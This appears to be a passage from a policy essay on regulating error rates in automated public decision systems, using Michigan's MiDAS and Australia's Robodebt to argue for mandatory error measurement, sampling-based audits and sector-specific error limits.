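A duty to measure errors would probably have exposed Michigan's system within weeks if auditors had contacted claimants and employers. Even a crude duty to publish appeal results would have helped. Appealed cases are a biased sample, but a finding that judges upheld only 8% of them would have been alarming enough to justify a proper audit.

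The result of a Robodebt audit would have depended on what auditors checked the debts against. Checking whether the software followed its instructions could have shown nearly perfect accuracy even though every debt based on averaged income was unlawful. Comparing a sample of debts with payslips would have revealed people whose debts were too high. A lawyer could have found the legal fault without a sample by checking the averaging rule against the Social Security Act. Measurement duties therefore need to cover whether the rule is lawful as well as whether the software applies it.

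The EU AI Act might not have covered MiDAS or Robodebt, even if it had been fully in force. Its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people, and MiDAS used programmed logic trees while Robodebt used a simple average. Whether the Act excludes a particular system would depend on that system's details. Simple software can do as much damage as AI, so a duty to measure errors would be safer if it depended on the effect of the decision instead of the technology behind it.

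### Should the law set a maximum error rate?

The argument for a fixed limit is strongest where the state punishes people. None of the general rules above requires a system to stop when most of its fraud findings are wrong. They let the organisation or its regulator decide what words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" mean, and an organisation that profits from its errors has a reason to interpret them in its own favour. A fixed limit would give courts and auditors something definite to enforce.

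In a case like Michigan's, with about 3,000 automated fraud findings a month, checking the error rate would take a modest amount of work. If the law allowed at most 5% of findings to be wrong, the agency could show compliance at 95% confidence by auditing 59 randomly chosen findings if none were wrong, or 93 if one was.

The main difficulty is choosing which error rate to limit. Michigan's reviews reversed about 44,000 unappealed findings. If MiDAS had checked two million claims, those errors would have been 2.2% of all claims, so the agency could have met a 5% limit even though 70% of its accusations were wrong. A law would have to specify the denominator, what counts as an error and who labels the cases. These choices matter more than whether the limit is 4% or 5%.

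A single limit also can't suit every decision. A 1% error rate is serious for fraud penalties but may be tolerable for hiding advertisements. A limit on wrong refusals could encourage a benefits agency to approve more fraudulent claims, unless the law limited those too. Small organisations might never have enough cases to prove that their rate of a rare error is below the limit. Penalties for measured rates above the limit also give organisations a reason to choose lenient auditors.

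A reasonable compromise would be to set the method for measuring errors in general law and the error limits in rules for particular sectors. The general law could require random samples, independent labels, separate results for each type of decision and publication of the upper bound on the error rate. A benefits regulator could then set a strict error limit for automated penalties, and a media regulator could set a different one for removed posts. For decisions that take people's money or accuse them of wrongdoing, the law should also require the agency to stop automatic decisions when the upper bound exceeds the limit, and to review those it has already made without waiting for people to appeal.
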